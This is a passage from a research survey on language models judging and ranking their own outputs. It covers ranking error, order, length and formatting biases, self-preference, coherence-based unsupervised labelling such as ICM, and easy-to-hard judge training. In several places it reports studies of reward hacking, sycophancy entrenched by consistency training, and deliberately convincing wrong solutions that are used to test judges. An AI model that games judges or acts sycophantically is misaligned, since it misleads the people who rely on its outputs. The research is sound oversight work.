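Buvanesh and colleagues measure a self-ranking by its ranking error. They take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect output for a task, and count the pairs in which the incorrect output scores at least as high:

ranking error = misranked pairs / (correct outputs × incorrect outputs)

With three correct and five incorrect outputs, there are 15 pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. If the model misranks four of them, the ranking error is 4/15, or 0.27. Ties count as errors, so a judge that gives every output a 10 has a ranking error of 1. A judge that assigns random scores without ties averages 0.5.

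Because scores vary from one run to the next, each pair has some probability p of being misranked. The expected ranking error is the average of p over all pairs. Buvanesh and colleagues split each pair's contribution into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

Here p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. Variance is highest at p = 0.5, when the model is equally likely to rank the pair either way, and zero when the model always gives the same order, whether right or wrong. Squared bias is zero only if the model never misranks the pair.

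Two judges can have the same ranking error for different reasons. In the table below, one judge misranks every pair 30% of the time, while the other always misranks the same 30% of pairs and gets the rest right. The last row shows the result when each judge compares every pair 25 times independently and the majority decides.

| | Every pair misranked 30% of the time | The same 30% of pairs always misranked |
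|---|---|---|
| Ranking error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Squared bias | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking error after 25 judgements | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Repeating the judgement almost eliminates the error in the left column but does not reduce the error in the right column. The left column's squared bias also falls, from 0.09 to about 0.0003, so squared bias measured after one judgement includes some error that repetition can remove. Only the error that remains after many repetitions is systematic.

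If a model misranks a pair of outputs more than half the time, asking it repeatedly and taking the majority vote makes the wrong ranking more likely. If a program averages the model's scores instead, the ranking settles on whichever output has the higher expected score, even if the other output is better.

### What more computation does to the error

Buvanesh and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition (HMMT), 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym. Each model wrote 128 solutions to each problem and then ranked them. The researchers compared three scoring methods: scoring each solution on its own, Singh and colleagues' tournament, and their own method, SCORPIO, which scores solutions in random groups of four.

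On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO put a correct solution at the top of its ranking 2 to 7 percentage points more often than the better of the other two methods did. On programming, all three did about equally well. But on average across the two models and three tasks, SCORPIO's accuracy was 14.3 points below what a perfect judge would have achieved with the same 128 solutions.

Even a low ranking error can leave a gap like this when correct solutions are rare. If only one of 128 solutions is correct and the ranking error is 0.05, on average about six wrong solutions score at least as high as the correct one.

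More rounds of scoring made the rankings more stable without making them much more accurate. Going from 10 to 20 rounds reduced SCORPIO's variance by 19% to 28% but changed its squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. By extending the trend in variance, the researchers estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error with unlimited rounds.

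A share close to 100% follows almost directly from the definition. As the average scores settle, nearly every pair is ranked either always correctly or always incorrectly, so its variance disappears. Any judge that still makes mistakes at that point would have a similar share. The size of the remaining error matters more. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own solutions, the ranking error after 20 rounds was 0.17 on mathematics and 0.23 on programming.

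Kwok and colleagues' results also suggest that repeating evaluations helps only a little. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. Increasing the number of evaluations from one to 16 raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 74.7% to 77.4%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had the same difficulty. Buvanesh and colleagues had it make eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and rank summaries of the attempts. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below that of a perfect judge. They have not published the same test for the newest models.

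Using a different model as the judge helped more than repeating the judgement. When GPT-OSS-20B ranked Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, the ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 on programming. The share of top-ranked solutions that were correct rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming.

GPT-OSS-20B is also a more capable model, so this improvement does not show that a judge is better because it is an outside model. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the solutions, also reduced the bias. Gemma-4-E4B is a fairer comparison, and its squared bias on programming was about the same as Qwen3.5-4B's. These two judges disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, so they made partly different mistakes. How much models' errors overlap matters for any method that uses one model to check another.

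### Order, length and formatting

Some systematic errors come from features unrelated to whether an answer is correct. The best known is the order in which a judge sees the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that in studies from 2024 and 2025, many judges changed their verdict in 25% to 50% of cases when researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

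Norman and colleagues measured how much the order of two answers affected which one a model chose. They tested 21 models, showing each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignored position would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Newer and larger models were generally less affected by order.

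Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had strong order biases but gave very consistent verdicts when they judged the same pair in the same order again. A developer who checked only for this consistency would have rated both highly. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the bias, and averaging the two results removes most of it.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no order bias in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the test gave judges two identical answers and let them call a tie, so they only had to notice that the answers were the same. Norman and colleagues paired different answers to the same question, which is closer to how developers use judges.

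The evidence on length is also mixed. Early judges often preferred longer answers, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 models. Soumik tested 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Norman and colleagues also tested, clearly preferred the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. The padded pairs isolate length better because the content stays nearly the same, though 50 is a small sample.

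Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

These effects matter less when the outputs all have a similar length and format, as one model's solutions to the same problem often do. In training they matter more, because a model could raise its score just by adding headings.

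### Preference for one's own text

Early studies also found that models prefer their own outputs to those of other models. This preference may be right if a model's answers are better, so later studies looked at cases where a model chose its own answer even though it was worse.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this still doesn't isolate self-preference. A question that a model got wrong is probably difficult for it, so the model may misjudge anyone's answer to that question. The researchers repeated four earlier experiments with a control. A judge compared its own wrong answer with a better one, then compared another model's wrong answer to the same question with that better answer. If the judge favours its own text, it should choose the wrong answer more often when it wrote that answer.

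Subtracting the control left only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B still had a real preference of 19.3 points, down from an apparent 62.0%.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so that no model could favour its own writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the models did not know which model had made each choice. When the researchers added labels, the models gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false.

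Self-preference does appear in current models when they judge ordinary text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own author

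A rank of 1 is best, so a positive result means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this preference slightly, whereas Chae and colleagues' labels increased it.

Ansari and colleagues compare different judges' opinions of the same answer, so a model's preference for its own answer cannot be due to that answer being better. But the comparison does not establish whether the model or the other judges are right, because the average of seven other models could also be wrong. A model can also prefer its own answer without recognising its style. For example, a model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it when answering and approve of the recommendation when judging. Recognition may still contribute, since *Self-Preference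 Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger self-preference for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

The beliefs that shape a model's outputs can also affect how it ranks them. If the model usually makes a certain mistake, it may rank the outputs that contain the mistake above the few that avoid it. When a model ranks only its own outputs, favouring them all equally does not change their order.

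### When checking is easier than producing

Self-ranking is useful only if a model can recognise a good output more often than it produces one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures this as verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 percentage points. If the judge instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 3 points.

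Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. Checking answers helped most on mathematical and logical tasks. For example, a checker can go through a filled-in Sudoku grid row by row without solving the puzzle again. The gains were small on every task when models checked their own answers. They were larger when the checker came from a different model family, especially when its own answers to the problems were least like the ones it was checking.

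*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence for difficult mathematics. It had three models check their own solutions to open-ended problems step by step, and compared their verdicts with human annotations. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have equal shares, so on those problems the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. This shows that models can find some of their own mistakes in long proofs, but not that they can reliably tell whether a whole proof is valid.

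Checking has less of an advantage over generating when the task is to recall facts. To check the year in which a little-known treaty was signed, a model without a search engine has to rely on the same memory it used to answer. *The Future of Facts* cites earlier work that found no gap between generating and checking on a set of factual questions. Checking can even be harder than generating. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites a study in which models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at telling which ones were correct.

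If a task has no separate way to check an answer, a judge often has to solve the problem itself and compare the results. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models that solved more problems also judged other answers more accurately. When they put the correct answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose to about 95% for all the models they tested, so most of the errors came from not knowing the answer.

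Models still misjudged answers to between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they had solved correctly. Some of these errors may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once may fail the next time. Sun and colleagues also found that models were worse at solving problems while judging answers than when asked only for a solution.

A judge that gets a problem wrong may reject a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems with known answers. The harder the problem, the more often judges rejected correct solutions, and in some of these cases the judge had made a mistake in its own working. For wrong solutions, the ability of the model that wrote them mattered more than the problem's difficulty, and judges found strong models' errors harder to spot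 than weak models' errors.

As models improve, they check their work more while writing. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A separate check by the same model is then less useful, because the mistakes left in the answer are often ones the model has already missed once.

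## Drawing a ranking from a model's own consistency

A self-ranking covers the outputs for one task at a time. A model can also label thousands of comparisons from many tasks, while a program searches for the set of labels that fits together best. This is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge and abilities it already has, without human labels.

The idea depends on what a model learns before it is trained on human preferences. At that stage it is a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text. A model can more easily predict the replies to a wrong proof on a mathematics forum if it internally represents whether the proof is correct. It may therefore already distinguish good outputs from bad ones, even if its answers don't show this when someone asks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports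 such a gap. When asked directly whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, a pretrained Llama model was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. After training on labels it had produced itself, it was right 77% of the time.

A blog post on the paper *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* gives the main reason to hope that this could work beyond human ability. Human labels get worse as tasks become too hard for people, but a method that never uses them need not change when a model passes human level.

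### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), turns each comparison of two responses into two claims to be labelled true or false: "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" and the reverse. ICM then scores a whole set of labels on two criteria.

One is mutual predictability. The program hides one label, puts all the other labelled claims in the model's prompt as examples, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

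P(D) = sum over all claims of log P(label | claim, all other labelled claims)

Here D is the labelled set. P(D) is at most zero, and it is close to zero when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can pick up from the examples. But labelling every claim "True" is also a very predictable pattern, so it brings P(D) close to zero too.

To exclude such solutions, ICM also counts contradictions. If "A is better than B" is true, "B is better than A" must be false. For mathematics problems, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be correct. If I(D) is the number of contradictions, the score is

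U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

A set of 2,000 claims has 2^2000 possible labellings, far too many to try, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim. It may already have a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled claims that are logically tied to labelled ones are about 100 times as likely to come up.
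3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims involved and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the new set if its score is higher than the old one. If it is lower by an amount d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

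Accepting a worse set now and then helps the search escape labellings that no single change can improve. T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps, so the chance of accepting a loss of five points drops from 61% to 2%. On average, the search took two to four steps per claim.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose a model has written three answers, A, B and C, and the current labels mark four claims as true: "A is better than B", "B is better than C", "A is better than C" and "C is better than A". The last two contradict each other, so the repair step compares the two consistent ways of labelling those two claims. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

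| "A better than C" | "C better than A" | Probability of each of the four labels, given the other three | P(D) | Contradictions | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | −3.26 | 1 | −164.0 |
| True | False | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False | True | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.41 | 0 | −120.4 |

ICM marks "C is better than A" as false, which leaves the ranking A, B, C.

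Almost all of the difference in score comes from predictability. A contradiction lowers the score by one point, while halving the probability of a single label lowers it by 50 × 0.69, or about 35 points. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions in place, so they added the repair step.

The bottom row of the table is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. ICM's consistency rule allows this because it only compares the two directions of a single comparison. The cycle scores lower here only because it is less predictable to the model.

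Reversing every label would give the ranking C, B, A, which is just as consistent. The reversed labels might also be fairly predictable, since a model can learn from examples that "True" marks the worse answer. Only the model's prior understanding of the word "better" favours the right direction. Wen and colleagues tested this risk by starting the search with entirely wrong labels on one task. Accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the early mistakes.

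### Results on tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three sets of about 2,000 to 2,600 training claims. In GSM8K verification, the task is to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it is to judge whether an answer is true, using questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it is to judge which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. The table shows how often a pretrained Llama model was right on new items before and after training on labels from different sources.

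| Source of the labels | GSM8K verification | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Answer key, or for Alpaca one person per pair | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |

On the two tasks with an answer key, ICM came within about one point of training on the correct labels. Alpaca has no answer key and uses the majority view of four people as its test labels, so its result shows that ICM predicted a panel's preferences better than training on single raters' labels did.

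The author-gender task is closer to cases where human comparisons fail. The model is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to say which the man wrote. The bloggers' stated genders serve as ground truth. Five experienced readers were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. ICM reached 79.7%, and correct labels gave 80.5%. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study an ability that models have and people lack, not to improve that ability.

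They also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model. The comparisons were too long to fit in one prompt, so they split 5,000 of them into groups. For each group, they trained a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups and had it relabel that group. They then trained a reward model on the final labels and used it for reinforcement learning over 250,000 attempts at tasks. They trained a second assistant the same way on Anthropic's own human labels. The two assistants had similar average scores, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, these scores came from Claude 4 Opus's reward model, not from people or an answer key.

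The difference was clearer in the reward models themselves. With 5,000 comparisons each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets its accuracy was 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

### How much the search contributes

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods do almost as well. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correct examples. The examples apparently help by showing the model what kind of task it faces. A second method closed 83% to 100% of the gap. It feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples and removes contradictions, without searching for the most predictable set.

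They also improved the prompts by removing a stray space at the end. On the author-gender task, asking the model directly then gave about 75% accuracy, compared with about 65% in the original study. Prompting it with correct examples gave about 78%. The model does have an ability that people lack, but most of it was available without any search.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. Other researchers reported similar trouble. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched theirs. They had been sceptical of their own results at first, and one of them had replicated the findings with separate code on another model. The original figures may well be right, but the search seems fragile.

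Other methods use a model's agreement with itself without running ICM's search. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare answers by rewarding it for agreeing with its own usual verdict. They calculated this verdict for each pair of answers by combining the average of eight current verdicts with the average label from earlier rounds, and gave no reward if the two cancelled out. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests of judging from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% after similar training on human labels. All such methods assume that consistency among a model's answers "correlates positively with their correctness" (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, 2026).

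### Why coherence might lead to the truth

The case for ICM as a way to supervise work that people cannot judge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The pretrained model represents the concept that people care about, such as whether an answer is correct.
2. Of all the concepts that could sort these outputs, it is the one under which the labels are most coherent for the model.
3. A search for the most coherent labels will therefore find it.

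**The concept is present in the model.** The experiments support this for school mathematics, well-known misconceptions and writing style. This is less likely to hold for knowledge at the edge of the model's abilities. Shrivastava and colleagues enlarged the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples. Training on correct labels then improved accuracy by about another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near chance. Unlike correct labels, which can teach a model something new, its own labels can only bring out what is already there.

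Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found a similar limit in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, where they used ICM to predict how different groups of people answer survey questions. ICM matched real survey labels on average, but it did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. The researchers suspect that the training text represents some groups poorly. ICM also lowered performance on three of four tasks with OLMo-3-7B, the smallest model they tested.

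**The concept is the most coherent one available.** Researchers call a concept salient if the model readily uses it to make sense of a set of examples. Wen and colleagues tested a case where the right concept could not be salient. They supposed that someone prefers poems that mention the sun, made pairs in which only one poem did, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because a model's general idea of a good poem does not involve the sun. A company's unusual house rules could cause the same problem, unless the claim itself states them.

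A worse failure can occur when another concept is more salient than truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) examined an earlier method that searches a model's internals for a signal that flips between a statement and its negation. It proved that arbitrary features, not just truth, satisfy this condition, and showed in experiments that such methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. Wen and colleagues designed mutual predictability to narrow the set of features that qualify by also requiring the labels to follow a pattern across many examples, but political opinions follow patterns too and so could also qualify.

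In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of unsupervised methods on data with competing features. In one test, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt described a character agreeing with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the task given in the prompt was to judge whether public statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The study replaced ICM with a method based on repeated prediction that needs less compute, so it does not measure how often ICM itself would fail.

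Human opinion is the most worrying competitor to the truth, because the two often agree. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that people often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the true one. Suppose nine tenths of a set of medical claims are uncontroversial and the rest involve a mistake that most doctors make. The labels "what is true" and "what doctors would say" differ only on that last tenth, and the second set may be more predictable. Mahbub and colleagues show that ICM can recover opinions as well as facts. When they used it to label the views of Democrats, Republicans and independents, training examples with its labels gave 81.9% accuracy, against 81.0% with real survey labels. The prompt named the group, so recovering that group's opinions was the correct result, but the score itself does not distinguish a coherent set of opinions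 from a coherent set of facts.

Human opinion may be the right target for some judgements, such as moral ones, but agreeing with experts on a factual question they get wrong would be a failure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with ICM labels agreed with reference moral judgements 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, a rate close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

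The TruthfulQA result only partly answers this worry. ICM reached about 91% accuracy on questions that many people get wrong, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the logical rule for this task leaked information from the answer key. The rule required answers with the same label in the key to get the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that is not a national capital, and the key gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label. If the model confidently labels one of these as incorrect, the rule forces it to reject the others too. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was only moderately lower without the rule, so the leak does not explain the whole result. The misconceptions are also famous, and the training text often contains corrections of them, whereas it would contain none for an error that nobody has noticed yet.

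**The search may not find the most coherent set of labels.** Even if the right concept is the most coherent one, the program may stop at a worse set or, as in the failed reproductions, find a good set and then move away from it. Without ground truth, nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall, so Shrivastava and colleagues chose not to report their best intermediate results.

### Coherence as a preference for simpler answers

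Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one after another:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

ICM's predictability score is a close relative, which conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

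In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Mustard is more popular on burgers than mayonnaise, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup beats mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair of answers, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. The most coherent set of answers can therefore differ from the most likely answer to each question taken separately.

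Without its minus sign, χ is the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the same model. A coherent set is a short one. Preferring short descriptions is a standard form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions so that a learner does not fit accidents in its data. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of a set of answers on all questions differs from its accuracy on N randomly chosen labelled questions by at most

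√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 15 percentage points for a set that takes 20 bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. Under certain conditions, a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process.

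The guarantee needs labelled questions, and ICM has none for its task. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining text serves as those labelled questions, and they give an informal argument for this. They also point out that a method that maximises a lower bound is not necessarily the best in practice, and they have not compared the method with other forms of regularisation.

Qiu and colleagues also address the objection that falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, can be coherent. They argue that a theory that contradicts the pretraining text has low coherence from the start, and that stronger reasoning should expose more hidden contradictions. This is a good reply for falsehoods that conflict with most of what people write, but it does not cover mistakes in the text itself. They also leave open whether the available evidence is enough to single out one correct set of beliefs.

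Their small experiments are encouraging but show the same difficulty in knowing when to stop. A model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run came about halfway through and averaged 45.9%, but identifying it required an answer key. In another experiment, a very small model judged mathematics solutions by GPT-5, some of them deliberately "incorrect but convincing". The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it judged each solution separately. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions raised each other's probability. GPT-5 had not been trained against this measure, so the result does not show that the measure would work against a model that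 had been.

### When the consistent behaviour is a bad one

Consistency could also reinforce a fault that a model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this with seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on bad examples to give each model one of four faults, which produced 108 faulty models. They then applied the consistency methods in 602 runs and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

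The faults were reward hacking, broad misbehaviour learned from narrow examples such as reckless financial advice, reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, and sycophancy. After learning to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, the sycophantic models also confirmed wrong ones.

Five of the methods have the model write or choose its own training answers, for instance by taking the most confident of three attempts. The other two train the model to respond to a prompt containing a biasing cue the same way it would if the cue were absent. One matches the model's answers across the two versions of the prompt, and the other matches its internal activity.

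| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Average change from matching answers | Average change from matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad misbehaviour | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Misleading cues | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Labels from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

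The cause is less clear than the title suggests. Training a model on its own ordinary answers, with no selection or revision, also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points, and left sycophancy almost unchanged. When the model revised its answers before training on them, sycophancy rose by 7.8 points. But choosing answers with a separate reward model also made sycophancy more common, so the increase does not require a model to agree with itself. The effect also varied by kind of model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in pretrained Llama models but barely changed on average in those that had been through RLHF before the researchers added the fault.

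Africa and Mani used artificial faults and did not test ICM. Their results are still relevant to it, because ICM also starts from a pretrained model and keeps what is stable. If a model reliably favours answers that agree with the user, that preference is predictable from one comparison to the next and breaks no logical rule.

### What people can check

A program can find every pair of contradictory labels and every cycle. People can compare the labels with any known answers. They can also test whether the labels track a rival concept they suspect, for example by adding a sentence of agreement to a random half of the outputs and seeing whether the labels change. Repeating the search from different random labels can reveal further errors, because if two runs disagree about a claim, one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, since both runs may be wrong.

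People can also supply labels where the model is least certain. Mahbub and colleagues did this for groups that the model represented poorly, and it worked better than getting the same number of labels on arbitrary questions. This helps only if the model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no objective answer, and found that the unsupervised methods were about equally confident on both.

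The individual labels are much harder to check. "Response A is better: True" comes with no reason, quotation or calculation. Each label depends on every other label in the set, so a person cannot find a mistake by following a chain of argument. Someone who cannot compare the two responses unaided is no better able to compare them after seeing the label, so the label is not a judgement they can check. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles that the labels apply and confirm that the model interprets them as intended.

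Errors can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. Nobody would have correct labels for those cases, and people might not notice that a detector had learned the wrong concept until a serious failure.

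## Training a judge where people can check and using it where they cannot

When a model produces its own labels, people have little to check. Developers can instead train a judge on tasks where people have reliable labels, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and then have it rank outputs on harder tasks where nobody has them.

A judge's ranking error is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that it misranks. Let err(E) be its ranking error on the checkable tasks and err(H) its error on the harder ones. Developers can measure err(E), but they need err(H) to be low. They therefore have to assume that the difference, err(H) − err(E), is small, and a low err(E) is not evidence that it is.

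Researchers study two versions of this approach. In easy-to-hard transfer, the judge learns from good labels on tasks that are easier than the ones it will later judge. In weak-to-strong generalisation, it learns from the kind of task it will later judge, but the labels are poor because they come from a supervisor less capable than the judge. For example, a company that wants a judge of research-level proofs could train it on correctly marked school mathematics, which relies on easy-to-hard transfer, or on undergraduates' verdicts about research proofs, which relies on weak-to-strong generalisation.

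### Good labels on easier tasks

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported an early success in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained both a solver and a judge on only levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The solver then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and a program chose the final answer whose solutions had the highest total score from the judge. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger solver got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right, while a plain majority vote over 256 solutions had reached at most 46.0%. The judge helped most on levels 4 and 5, which were not in its training data. But those problems share their format and topics with the easier ones, so the judge only had to transfer its skill to harder problems of a similar kind.

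*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compared a judge trained on easier problems with one also trained on hard ones. It used the judges to weight votes between candidate solutions to hard geometry problems.

| Judge | Correct answers on hard problems |
|---|---|
| None, plain majority vote | 42.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, trained on easy and medium problems | 46.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, not trained for the task | 47.3% |
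| 7 billion parameters, trained on all levels | 53.4% |

Training the judge on easy and medium problems added 3.3 percentage points on hard problems, while including hard problems in the training added 10.5. The judge trained without hard problems had added only 3.6 to 5.4 points on easy and medium ones, so it remained useful on hard ones. But its gain there was less than a third of the gain from including hard problems, and a larger model with no special training did about as well. The 46.2% comes from a single training run.

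Transfer looks no more dependable for models that solve problems than for models that judge answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training models on easier questions did not consistently improve their performance on harder ones, or vice versa.

A judge's average accuracy can also hide where it fails. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. They were right about 90% of the time overall. A hard set contained mostly failed attempts whose records looked like successes. On that set, the best two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, recognised only about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures, and the most lenient judges accepted almost every failure. The researchers chose cases that judges tend to miss, so the drop is steeper than it would be on a random sample of difficult tasks. But training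 a model on a judge's verdicts also steers the model toward the cases the judge misses.

### Poor labels on the tasks that matter

Researchers at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023 by letting a small model stand in for human supervisors. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. A larger model learned only from those labels. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

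PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

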